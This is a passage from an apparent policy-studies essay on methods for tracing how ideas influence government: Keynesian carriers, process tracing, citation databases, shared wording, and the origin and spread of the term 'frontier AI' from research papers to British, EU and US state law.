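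Ideas sometimes enter government with the people who hold them. Margaret Weir explains the fortunes of Keynesian economics partly by the careers of its carriers, people whose Keynesian beliefs were known before they took office. In the United States, posts changed hands often, and Keynesians entered federal agencies quickly in the 1930s. But authority was scattered and they served at the president's pleasure, so the policy never became secure. The British Treasury was run by career officials and kept newcomers out until the Second World War, when the government recruited Keynesian economists, including Keynes, to help manage the war economy. Once they were inside, the same rigid system protected them, and their ideas dominated British economic policy for about 30 years.

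To use carriers as evidence, we need to know what they believed when they had little reason to pretend, for example from their academic work. They must also have had real influence in a body that mattered. The harder problem is that politicians may appoint experts to justify a decision they have already made. Jacobs suggests looking at later decisions, since an expert whom one minister appointed for convenience may keep the post, and keep acting on the same beliefs, long after that minister has gone.

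### Evidence in the decision itself

Johnston found that China largely cooperated with arms-control measures that did little to constrain its military and rejected those that would have constrained it seriously. This is how a government seeking a better image would act, whereas one that had come to believe in arms control would have accepted some of the serious constraints.

A policy's details can be evidence against the influence of one idea without ruling out another. President George W. Bush's administration presented its 2001 tax cuts partly as a quick stimulus for a slowing economy, yet most of the cuts were delayed, and most went to wealthy people, who were least likely to spend the money. That is evidence against a belief in quick stimulus as the motive. It fits a wish to reward wealthy supporters, but as Jacobs notes, it also fits a sincere belief that cutting taxes on the rich produces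 long-run growth. Most laws are also compromises, so a clause that doesn't fit an idea may have been included to win somebody's vote. Jacobs would check whether the clause matches the demands of someone who could have blocked the law.

Some philosophers doubt that evidence from a single case can show causation. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang 2026) discusses Runhardt's objection to a study of the Second Chechen War. The study found that foreign insurgents arrived, training camps followed, and suicide bombings came after the camps. Runhardt objected that this established the order of events, but not whether the bombings would have happened without the camps. On this view, we also need to compare the war with similar conflicts that foreign insurgents never joined.

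Wang's partial answer is that different causes usually leave different marks on an outcome. If the recession of 2008–09 helped Europe's populist parties, they should have gained support soon afterwards, and most of all in the regions that suffered most. Similarly, if belief in catastrophic danger produced an AI law, the law should be strictest about the capabilities that believers fear. This seems right, but it depends on assumptions about how each cause normally works, and AI policy has few earlier cases to base them on.

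People can also build an idea into an institution. In the late nineteenth century, American politicians who agreed on protectionism created expert bodies to advise on tariffs, but left the power to set them mainly with Congress, whose members had reason to protect local producers. By Goldstein's account, these arrangements supported protection for another 60 years. Jacobs calls such institutions anchors, and infers from them both that the idea was once influential and that it may keep shaping decisions after its believers have left. Both inferences depend on why people built the institution. A minister could found an AI safety institute because she fears the technology or because she wants the prestige of hosting one.

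The last of the 2011 strategies is to weaken the rival explanation directly. If officials could have served their interests equally well in several ways, interest alone cannot explain which way they chose. Goldstein argues that several other trade policies would have served the postwar American economy at least as well as free trade did. Erik Bleich makes a similar point about riots in Britain between white people and black immigrants. Politicians could have blamed immigration or poverty, and the facts did not force them to treat the problem as one of race. This kind of evidence shows that an idea could have influenced the choice, but not that one did. The strategy also works best in crises, when interests are least clear, so a researcher who studies only crises will overstate how much ideas matter in general.

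### Four explanations compared

The three explanations for the British taskforce's new name (belief, pressure from advocates and a hook) apply whenever a government takes up an AI safety concept. A fourth possibility is a **shared shock**, an event that influenced both the advocates and the government at about the same time. The obvious candidate is the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation.

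| Explanation | Timing | Private records | Details of the rule | Once the pressure stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Officials meet the idea before they decide | They reason with it, even where it is inconvenient | Costly and obscure clauses serve the idea's purpose too | They keep making choices that fit the idea |
| Pressure from advocates | Decisions follow meetings, letters and proposed amendments | They discuss who wants what and who could cause trouble | The text follows the requests of whoever has most leverage | Commitment weakens, especially if opponents keep pressing |
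| Hook | The plan exists before the idea enters the discussion | They discuss other aims, and the idea comes up when they plan the announcement | The idea is prominent in titles and preambles, but the duties would be the same without it | The wording changes when a better label appears, and the plan continues |
| Shared shock | Governments act soon after the event, including those that advocates never reached | They cite the event, the press and their own experience | The rule deals with what the event made visible | Attention rises and falls with events |

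The European Union shows how timing can count against the simplest version of the shock explanation. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute and others told the European Commission in August 2021 that its draft AI Act did not address general-purpose AI. Slovenia raised the subject among member states that November, and France advanced a proposal in 2022. Uuk works for the institute and has a reason to stress its early involvement, but Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms* also places the member states' agreement to regulate such models just before the release of ChatGPT, which then "reshuffled the debate". ChatGPT's release therefore cannot have put general-purpose AI on the agenda, although it may well explain the urgency in 2023. The early dates do not show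 whether policymakers acted out of belief or under pressure, because the institute explained the idea and lobbied for it in the same submission.

The content of a rule may be a better guide than its date to where officials got their concerns. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* points out that the opportunity for AI legislation opened in 2022, before most of the capabilities that could do large-scale harm had appeared. Officials who tried ChatGPT could see that it wrote fluent essays and made things up, but they could not see it helping someone make a biological weapon. If a rule from 2023 focuses on weapons, officials must have got that concern from somewhere else.

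A statute stays in force whether or not anyone still believes in the idea behind it, so the useful evidence of lasting belief comes from choices that somebody has to make again, such as budgets, appointments and enforcement decisions. Changes of government in Britain and the United States later provided a test of this kind. A hook can also turn into a belief, as when a minister comes to believe her own speeches. Her later loyalty to the idea would be sincere, but it would be weak evidence of why she first took it up. Jacobsen quotes Stephen Krasner, a strong proponent of the hook explanation, as accepting that ideas affect behaviour once institutions embody them.

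An example with invented numbers shows why some evidence is much more useful than the rest. Suppose an investigator first gives each of the four explanations a 25% chance. She then finds an official text that uses a term from a recent paper. She would expect to find such a text 90% of the time if the explanation were belief, pressure or hook, and 60% of the time if it were a shared shock. Dividing the 90 for belief by the total of all four figures, 330, gives belief a chance of about 27%, barely more than the 25% she started with.

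Now suppose she applies a smoking-gun test by looking for a private minute in which an official uses the concept to defend a costly clause that no outsider had requested. Such a minute might turn up 30% of the time under belief, but only 3% under pressure, 2% under hook and 5% under shared shock. If the chance of belief again starts at 25%, finding the minute raises it to 30 divided by 40, or 75%. Not finding one lowers it only to about 19%.

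The arithmetic assumes that exactly one explanation is true. Zaks (2017) writes in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* that explanations that exclude each other are exceedingly rare in social science, and that the same evidence can support different, even contradictory, conclusions once researchers account for how the rivals are related. For example, a shock may make officials willing to listen to an idea they had ignored for years, roughly as the war did for Keynesian economists at the Treasury. Belief and pressure are the two explanations most likely to be confused, because advocacy can be part of either.

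### Advocates as a channel and as a source of pressure

Advocates act as a channel when they explain an idea to officials who come to believe it and act on that belief. They apply pressure when they change what officials stand to gain or lose, such as by offering praise, threatening criticism, or giving or withholding cooperation. An advocate can do both in one meeting. A researcher from an AI company might give a minister a convincing account of dangerous capabilities and leave her thinking that the company will be more helpful if she acts on the account.

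A record of meetings is therefore weak evidence of whether officials acted from belief or under pressure. Even officials who believed the idea must have heard it from someone, most likely from people who wanted it adopted. The American organisations that trained Chinese officials were committed to arms control, and Johnston was right to count them as a possible transmission path.

Jacobsen remarks that people who promote policy ideas usually gain when governments adopt them. This is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't settle whether the idea or its advocates had the influence, because someone who stands to gain can still persuade an official with a sound argument. We need to find out why the official acted.

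The best evidence comes from cases where an idea supports a policy that its advocates do not want. Suppose AI companies promote the concept of a frontier model, and a regulator then uses it to justify a testing requirement that the same companies oppose. Pressure from the companies cannot explain the requirement, though pressure from someone else might. If officials applied the concept to a question on which nobody had lobbied them, that would also suggest they believed in it. If they instead changed position as soon as the advocates did, without asking for reasons, that would suggest pressure. These tests should be applied to Britain in 2023.

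People who believe in an idea can provide a cleaner test of its influence when they gain power for unrelated reasons. Parsons, a political scientist who reviewed research on how ideas become influential, lists this as one of four common ways it happens. If nobody appointed these believers for the sake of the idea and no campaign put them in office, what they do there is better evidence of the idea's own effect. The British Keynesians come close to this case, since the government needed economists to run a war.

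Parsons also notes that an idea can bring together people who would otherwise have had no reason to cooperate, which causes more trouble for the comparison. The company employees and institute researchers who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* may have been able to sign the same paper only because it focused narrowly on the most capable models. In that case, part of the pressure on officials was an effect of the idea. We can no longer simply imagine the same campaign for a different idea, because some of the campaigners would not have joined it. An investigator would have to study how the coalition formed before examining its dealings with ministers.

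## Citations, shared wording and word counts as evidence

British cabinet papers normally stay closed for 20 years, so anyone studying the decisions of 2023 has to work mostly from published text. A published document can cite the work an idea came from, repeat that work's wording, or use its vocabulary. Computers can collect all three kinds of trace in large numbers with little effort. These traces can help to establish that an idea had reached the drafters, and roughly when, but they don't show why officials acted as they did.

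### Citations and the Overton database

The usual tool for finding citations is Overton, a commercial database of policy documents. Its software crawls the websites of a curated list of governments, intergovernmental organisations, think tanks and charities, and collects what they publish (Szomszor and Adie, 2022, *Overton*; Adie works at the company). "Policy document" here includes white papers, clinical guidelines, parliamentary transcripts and legal texts. By June 2025 the database held about 17.5 million documents, 40% of them from the United States (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*).

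Overton's software searches each document for text that resembles a reference and extracts details such as title, source and year. It then searches Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, for a matching DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals give their articles. It matches references to other policy documents against Overton's own collection. Overton accepts missing some real references to avoid recording false ones, so its counts are probably too low.

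Governments cite research much less often than other organisations that write about policy. Murat and colleagues found at least one scholarly reference in 4.7% of government documents, compared with 20.9% of documents from intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% of those from think tanks. They suggest that officials may care less about evidence, or may consult research without citing it. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because governments publish a great many statutes and debate transcripts, which, unlike think-tank reports, usually have no footnotes.

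If only about one government document in 21 cites any research, a missing citation is weak evidence that officials ignored a paper, and we can't use it to rule out the paper's influence. A citation that does appear is more useful, because someone involved in the drafting must at least have known the paper existed.

AI research is especially hard to trace through citations. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, checked 18.3 million papers from 2010 to 2019 against Overton's records up to June 2020. Policy documents had cited 12.34% of the papers in the social sciences and humanities, but only 0.93% of those in mathematics and computer science. Citations also took years to accumulate. The share cited was 6.47% for papers published in 2010 and 0.78% for those published in 2019. Governments have become far more interested in AI since then, so the gap between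 fields may have narrowed, but a recent AI paper will probably still have few policy citations.

Preprints cause a more specific problem. AI researchers often post their papers on arXiv, a free server, and some never publish them in a journal. arXiv registers its DOIs with DataCite, a different registry from Crossref. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026), a study of American AI policy posted on arXiv, has a DataCite identifier, so a search of Crossref alone should miss it unless a journal later publishes a version. *Frontier AI Regulation* and the 2021 paper that introduced the term "foundation model" also came out as preprints. A low count for either in Overton might reflect where it appeared more than whether governments read it.

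### Where American officials get their science

*The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) uses Overton to study how research reaches government indirectly. It covers about 2 million US policy documents that 231 think tanks and more than 100 government bodies published between January 1998 and September 2021. It examines 81,163 cases in which a government body cited another policy document, and classes the cited document as "science-based" if it referred to at least one scientific publication.

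Officials mostly cited other government bodies in the 48,944 cases where the cited document contained no scientific references. In the other 32,219 cases, where the document contained some, think tanks were the most common source. They were especially prominent in Congress, where they accounted for close to 58% of the science-based documents cited.

A think tank is a likely intermediary between a scientific paper and an official text. A search for direct citations will miss this path, because a committee cites the think tank's report and only the report cites the paper. Overton records both citations, so an investigator can follow the chain. But a report counts as "science-based" if it has even one scientific reference, and the committee may have cited it for something unrelated to the paper.

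The think tanks' lead is also uneven. Kim and colleagues found that think tanks came first in 13 of 17 policy areas but in only 8 of 22 research fields, though those eight fields account for more than half of the citations. They also count the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates working papers by university economists, as a think tank, so some of what the study credits to think tanks is academic research that officials found through a think tank's website.

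Congressional committees tended to cite think tanks that shared the majority's politics. When Democrats controlled the House, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50% higher, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20% lower. Citation counts can't show whether members made up their minds first and then looked for support, as in Weiss's political model, or whether Democrats and Republicans sincerely trusted different experts, because we would expect the same pattern in either case.

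The study's data end more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so it has no direct evidence about frontier AI. Kim and colleagues also note that influence can spread through lobbying, private briefings and job changes without leaving a citation. Divya Siddarth's secondment to Britain's taskforce is one such route.

### Sorting the references of the California report

One reference list shows how much a citation count depends on the counting rule. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for a report on how California should govern AI. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025 and has 145 numbered references.

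The count below groups references by the issuing organisation named in each entry. Submissions and legal briefs count under the groups that filed them, university research centres count as universities, and associations of state officials count as government. Journal articles, conference papers, books and news stories have a separate row, because a publisher's name is weak evidence of who did the work.

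| Source named in the entry | References |
|---|---|
| Governments, including laws and court rulings | 31 |
| Companies and trade associations | 10 |
| Advocacy groups and research institutes | 9 |
| Universities | 6 |
| Journals, conferences, books and news outlets | 47 |
| No issuing organisation or outlet, usually just authors and a title | 42 |

Under this rule, governments are the largest named source and universities the smallest. That describes the report poorly, because academics wrote it largely from academic research. Many of the government entries are laws or agency pages on other subjects, including California's safety rules for stairways. The last two rows contain most of the university research and a good deal of company research. For example, an essay by Dario Amodei is listed under his name alone, with nothing to show that he runs Anthropic.

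Small changes to the rule for classifying sources also affect the counts. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology works much like a think tank, and counting its three reports under research institutes instead of universities would halve the university total. The *International AI Safety Report* counts as a government source because it has a British department's report number, although a large group of researchers wrote it.

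Most of the ten entries from companies and trade associations are weak evidence that industry shaped the California report's advice. Seven come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and six of those are system cards or model cards, in which a developer describes its own model and how it performed in tests. The report could cite such a document for facts about a model without accepting the company's views on regulation. Another of the ten is a 1980 publication by the American Petroleum Institute. The report draws lessons from energy policy, so this entry doesn't suggest that oil companies shaped its advice on AI.

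The number of references written by the report's own contributors is more informative. The report credits 23 contributors, and 21 of its references, or about one in seven, have at least one of them as an author. Bommasani is an author of 15. These references can't show that an outside idea persuaded the contributors, but those written before Newsom asked for their advice are evidence of what they already thought, which is the kind of evidence the test for carriers requires.

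The contributors acted as independent scholars, so their reference list shows at most what they had read and thought worth citing, not what Newsom or the legislature believed. To connect the report to the state's decisions, we need further evidence, such as the legislature's citation of it in SB 53.

Some influences on the report do not appear in its references. *Frontier AI Regulation* is not cited, but its lead author, Markus Anderljung, reviewed the draft and could put his arguments to the writers directly. Someone who looked only at citations might conclude that the paper had played no part. The working group also received more than 60 responses to the public draft and had promised not to attribute any of them to individuals, so if the writers borrowed an argument from a response, they could not say whose it was.

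Other references arrived too late to have shaped the report's main structure. The working group's March 2025 draft already had sections on transparency, adverse event reporting and the scope of regulation, and the final version kept them. Bommasani and colleagues say they added several paragraphs after the draft on new evidence of risks from frontier AI. Two sources in the final list, the system card for Claude Opus 4 and a paper on whether language models know when they are being evaluated, came out in May. These sources may still have strengthened the working group's confidence or persuaded readers.

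The additions were legitimate, since a report on AI should be up to date. But most official documents don't mark which references were added late, so every source in the final list looks like a reason for the conclusions. Where dated drafts exist, comparing them is the simplest way to find out which sources the authors had when they reached their conclusions.

### Searching for "frontier AI"

Counting words takes less work than tracing citations, but the results are easier to misread. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values" as a section of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations from July 2025. A search for "frontier AI" would count that heading, although it concerns political expression and has little to do with catastrophic harm. A looser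 search for "frontier" would also count the preamble, in which Trump describes "a new frontier of scientific discovery" (quoted in Carvao, 2025).

The same happens within the California report. Bommasani and colleagues define frontier models as the most capable foundation models, but they also write of "frontier AI breakthroughs" that could benefit farming and medicine. A search for "frontier" in the whole file would also count four entries in the reference list. Three have the word in the title of someone else's work, and one names an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Some people who commented on the draft said "frontier AI", "foundation models" and related terms were confusing, so even careful readers may not attach the intended meaning to each use.

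Word searches also miss documents that use another name for the same idea, such as Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act. Someone who searched both texts for "frontier model" could wrongly conclude that neither government was interested in the most capable systems.

A more careful count starts with a fixed set of documents and a rule for what to leave out, such as reference lists and the names of organisations. The investigator reads each occurrence in its sentence and records whether it refers to dangerous models, to the most capable models in general, or to something else. She should also compare rates rather than totals, because long documents contain more of almost every word.

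A rising count of a term in policy documents is weak evidence of influence. Once a term becomes fashionable, officials can pick it up from newspapers and each other without knowing which researchers first used it. Word counts are more useful for dating a term's arrival. If a ministry's documents never contain a term before a certain month and then contain it regularly, that narrows the period in which to look for a meeting, paper or new member of staff that may have introduced it.

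### Why a long, unusual phrase is better evidence

Two people writing about advanced AI could easily both choose the word "frontier", but they are much less likely to write the same unusual sentence unless one has read the other or both have copied a third source. The less likely a match would be if the later writer had never seen the earlier text, the more it should count as evidence of borrowing.

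Longer matches in wording can be much stronger evidence of copying. Suppose, for illustration, that a drafter working independently would choose each word of a phrase the same way one time in four. A two-word match would then arise by chance one time in 16, and a ten-word match less than once in a million. Real language is more predictable because words come in familiar groups, and legal language is more predictable still because bills share long, standard formulas for definitions and effective dates. So a phrase has to be unusual as well as long. "Trust but verify", the motto of the California report, would stand out in a paper on machine learning, but it was a political cliché decades earlier and anybody could have used it.

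Researchers use software to find passages that two documents share, then check which document came first. Pham and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University did this for 1,804 bills on AI and automated decision systems introduced in Congress and the states between 2023 and April 2025. According to Carvão and colleagues, the study traced how language spread from bill to bill, including text from model bills.

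Dates alone don't show how a clause spread. If two states pass the same clause a month apart, the second may have copied the first, or an advocacy group may have sent both the same model bill. Shared wording like this is good evidence that the text was passed along, but poor evidence that the legislators who used it believed in it. A legislator can introduce a bill that somebody else wrote because she agrees with it, because she owes its backers a favour, or because she has no staff to write her own.

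A shared combination of ideas can be as strong evidence of influence as a shared phrase. Bommasani and colleagues highlight three practical considerations for choosing a threshold: how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how difficult the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53, which the legislature passed three months later, lists very similar points for the yearly review of its definitions. A drafter might think of any one of these independently, but all three appear together in an act whose findings cite their report, so the drafters very likely took them from the report or from someone who helped write it.

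The review clause adopts the idea as a rule, although a modest one, since it affects how the state reviews its definitions but doesn't change developers' duties. It is also stronger evidence than the citation in the findings. Legislators could have added the citation for prestige after settling the text, but the review clause is obscure and would have impressed few voters.

Shared precise numbers, like shared long phrases, can be evidence of borrowing. The figure 10^26 operations recurs in American texts, as do closely matching definitions of frontier AI. But a round number is easier to arrive at independently than an odd one, and once a government has used a figure, others may copy it for consistency without any view on where it came from.

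### When a policy agrees with what people asked for

Often two texts share no distinctive wording, and an investigator can say only that a government did roughly what some group had wanted. The Action Plan is unusually useful for studying such cases because the White House asked the public for suggestions in February 2025 and then published all 10,068 submissions.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the submissions closely and sorted the full set with a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model put each submitter into one of three groups (large technology companies, small ones and civil society) and assigned each submission up to two of six outlooks on AI, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". In a trial, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on about 99% of the group assignments and 85% of the outlook assignments. The researchers dropped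 485 submissions that contained no usable policy suggestion.

They found that industry mostly wanted American leadership and light regulation, while civil society put more weight on trust, accountability and reducing harm. Industry submissions largely lacked advocacy for safety, with Anthropic's a notable exception. "Civil society" is an odd category here because it includes trade associations and large companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo, alongside universities and private individuals. The contrast between the groups would probably be sharper if the business lobbies were counted as industry.

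The study appeared in June, a month before the plan, so it compares the submitters with one another. Karakanta and colleagues later compared submissions with the plan itself using topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document is about each group. By their account, the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, while individuals' worries about AI's effect on life are less prominent. A reviewer at the technology site Engadget read the plan and reached a similar view. According to *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, the administration seemed ready to give the major AI companies nearly everything they had asked for, except copyright exemptions for training models.

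The administration had announced its general aims before anybody sent in a suggestion, so the submissions alone don't show that the companies wrote the policy. According to NITRD, the federal office that helped run the consultation, the notice asking for comments said that the plan would help sustain America's "AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. Trump had ordered the plan in January with the same aims. Companies that then asked for light regulation were asking for what he had already promised, and some may have chosen their words to match the notice. The companies may have influenced Trump before January, but their March submissions aren't evidence of that.

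Some agreement is also too general to suggest influence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that commenters wanted federal agencies to work with universities and industry, and that the plan directs them to do so. Most governments would have included that without being asked. Topic models have a related weakness, because they can classify both a letter that demands safety rules and one that opposes them as largely about safety. A plan may therefore cover the same subjects as a group's letter while rejecting its proposals.

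Better evidence would be a specific recommendation that only one group made, that the administration had given no earlier sign of favouring, and that appeared in the plan with its details intact. Researchers can now look for such cases fairly easily, because IFP, a Washington think tank, has used AI to extract the recommendations from all 10,068 submissions and put them in a searchable database. They would still need to check whether the group had made the same request privately before the consultation opened, and whether officials had thought of it first.

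## The term "frontier model" from research papers to state law

About two weeks before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Jack Stilgoe, a British scholar of responsible innovation, complained on social media that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda. He added that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for his source and said he understood that people had used the term earlier. The exchange prompted Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, to look for the term's origin in a dictionary, a news archive and a database of academic papers.

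### The phrase before 2023

The phrase is at least five years older than the summit. In *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept*, Nerlich (2023) reports that she found no entry for "frontier AI" in the Oxford English Dictionary, but did find "frontier" as an adjective for work at the cutting edge, with a 1955 example about guided missiles. She then searched the news archive Nexis and skimmed the results from 2006 onwards. Many were false hits that called AI the "next" or "final" frontier. The phrase itself appeared around 2018, and several of the early examples were Chinese. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported that China's science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". A month later *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning".

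Academic papers rarely used the phrase. Nerlich searched the academic database Scopus and found nine results for "frontier AI" and three for "frontier artificial intelligence". Chinese researchers wrote the earliest paper in each group, both in 2019, one about medicine and the other about finance.

The early examples Nerlich quotes all use the phrase for research, technologies or applications that the writer considers advanced, not for a class of models. The finance paper's list of frontier technologies even includes expert systems, which were decades old by then. "Frontier" doesn't mean danger in any of the examples. The medical paper raises ethical problems, but as a reason to govern medical AI well.

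Nerlich says that more research is needed. Her sources, news archives and journal databases, miss most of what AI companies and research institutes post on their own websites, and her account jumps from 2019 to 2023. Her examples make it very unlikely that OpenAI coined the phrase, but they don't show who first used it for a class of powerful models.

### Two definitions from researchers

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave one such definition. The paper came out in May, two months before *Frontier AI Regulation*, and was revised in September. It "loosely" defined the frontier as models that were close to or above the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and that also differed from other models in their scale, design or resulting mix of capabilities and behaviours.

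Both conditions were included because of danger, though a model did not have to be dangerous to meet them. More capable models give people more ways to cause harm, and researchers understand unfamiliar models less well. Under this definition, a close copy of a well-studied model would not be at the frontier, however capable it was.

In July, Anderljung and colleagues added danger to the definition, which now covered highly capable foundation models that "could" have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Seven people were authors of both papers, so the new definition did not come from a separate group. The authors chose "could" because they wanted some of their proposed rules to apply before anyone had established what a model was able to do. Their category was mainly about unreleased models. They did not think the models then on the market could cause harm on the scale they had in mind, but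 they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

The authors did not all agree on this definition. Some preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, whether or not these are dangerous. According to the paper, a definition that includes danger ties regulation to its purpose of public safety, but it requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is likely to be before deciding whether the rules apply. The authors also warned that their wording was too imprecise for a law.

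Ó hÉigeartaigh called this the first proper definition he could find, and described the authors as a few people from OpenAI but predominantly others. He was right by headcount, since seven of the 24 authors list OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft among their affiliations and an eighth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. But the paper credits only three people with the largest role, which included writing it and setting its direction. Two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI, and the third, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. GovAI introduced Anderljung and O'Keefe as the paper's lead authors in its *Webinar*, and OpenAI published the paper on its own website on 6 July.

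Stilgoe's claim is therefore wrong about the phrase but partly right about the meaning that mattered in 2023, because OpenAI's staff had a large part in writing the earliest known definition of "frontier AI" that includes danger.

### How danger left the British definition

Two more definitions appeared in July. On the 10th, Anderljung and two colleagues summarised the paper in a post on GovAI's website and reworded its definition slightly. On the 26th, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models by comparing them with other models, without mentioning danger, although the body's stated purpose was safety.

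The British government used the first of these definitions in early September and one similar to the second by the start of October. The table compares them with the term's other definitions over time.

| Text | Kind of model | Comparison with other models | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | General-purpose | Near or above the average of the most capable, and different from others | Not a condition |
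| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | "Highly capable foundation models" | None | Could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" |
| GovAI's post, July 2023 | "Highly capable foundation models" | None | Could have ones "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Large-scale models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" | "Exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | Not a condition |
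| British taskforce's renaming, 7 September 2023 | Same words as GovAI | None | Same words as GovAI |
| British summit texts, by October 2023 | "Highly capable general-purpose AI models" that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" | "Match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | Not a condition |
| EU AI Act, "high-impact capabilities", 2024 | General-purpose | Match or exceed the most advanced | Not a condition |
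| California, New York and Illinois, 2025–26 | Foundation models | None, only a compute threshold | Not a condition |

When the government renamed its taskforce on 7 September, UKTN reported a definition of frontier AI that repeats 20 consecutive words of GovAI's. Nerlich quotes the same words from the government's announcement and also traces them to GovAI's post. GovAI's text is two months older, so whoever drafted the announcement almost certainly had GovAI's wording in front of them.

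The government could have got the wording in several ways. The Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report, published the same day, shows how closely the taskforce was connected to the May paper. The report names Divya Siddarth, and it lists Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano as members of the taskforce's advisory board. All three co-wrote the paper. But the progress report does not define the term. Twelve days later, the statement to UK Parliament used a milder version, describing systems that "could pose significant risks to public safety and global security".

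By the start of October the UK government had a different definition. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the best of the day. The government said this built on existing definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors", without naming them. The corporate source is fairly easy to identify from the wording. "Can perform a wide variety of tasks" appears word for word in the Forum's definition, and the comparison with the most advanced models differs by only a few words. "Highly capable" probably came from the July paper or GovAI's post. The drafters replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", the term that Anderljung and colleagues had avoided.

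The British drafters also corrected a flaw in the Forum's definition, which required frontier models to exceed the most advanced existing models. Read literally, it covered only models that nobody had yet released, even though the Forum required its members to have deployed a frontier model. By adding "match or", the drafters included the models that people were already using. The UK government's discussion paper could therefore give the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples of frontier AI, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had doubted that any model on the market was dangerous enough to meet their standard.

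No public record explains why the government dropped danger from the definition, so the following reasons are guesses. The new wording may have let delegations agree on the summit's subject even if they disagreed about how dangerous the models were. Companies may also have found it easier to attend a meeting about the most advanced models than one whose title implied that their products threatened the public. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* calls the new wording "the government's chosen definition", which suggests that officials considered others.

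The summit's scope still depended partly on danger. It included general-purpose models that were advanced enough, but narrow systems, such as AI for bioengineering, only if they had dangerous capabilities. The introduction also said that the summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control, two of the main worries in the July paper. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Bristows, said that much of the summit's focus drew on that paper. Bristows was an outsider, but the texts support its reading. The government took its definition largely from the companies' Forum, while its account of the risks was closer to the researchers'.

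Even officials did not apply the new definition consistently. The annex says that future systems will need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". But the most advanced models in any year already meet the definition, because it compares them with the best models of that year. The annex seems to be describing a fixed level of ability that no model had reached, which is closer to the July paper's idea than to the definition it quotes.

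### "Match or exceed" in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "match or exceed" in its test for the "high-impact capabilities" that put a model in the "systemic risk" class. Like the British definition, this test changes as the technology improves and does not require anyone to show that a model is dangerous.

The European drafters could have borrowed the British wording, which was public months before the EU adopted the Act in 2024. The EU had also signed the Bletchley Declaration. But nobody appears to have documented a link, and the similar wording is weak evidence of one. "Match or exceed" is a common phrase, and anyone describing a leading group of models without naming them will probably refer to "the most advanced". Both sets of drafters could also have started from the Forum's definition. A drafter's note citing the British text would confirm that the EU borrowed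 from Britain, and a European draft with the same words dated before October 2023 would rule it out.

The two definitions also have very different effects. The British one set the scope of a two-day meeting, while the European one can place legal duties on a company whose model is in the higher class. The company therefore has a reason to argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Act lets it try to show this even if the model is above the compute threshold.

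### The three state laws

By August 2026, three American states had statutes on frontier AI. California put the term in the name of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) uses the term in its rules but not in its name. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the conservative think tank AEI, groups these two laws with Illinois's because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

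The California, New York and Illinois laws now share a definition. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's law at first differed from California's in two ways. It covered models whose training compute had cost at least $100 million, as well as distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, as does the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives.

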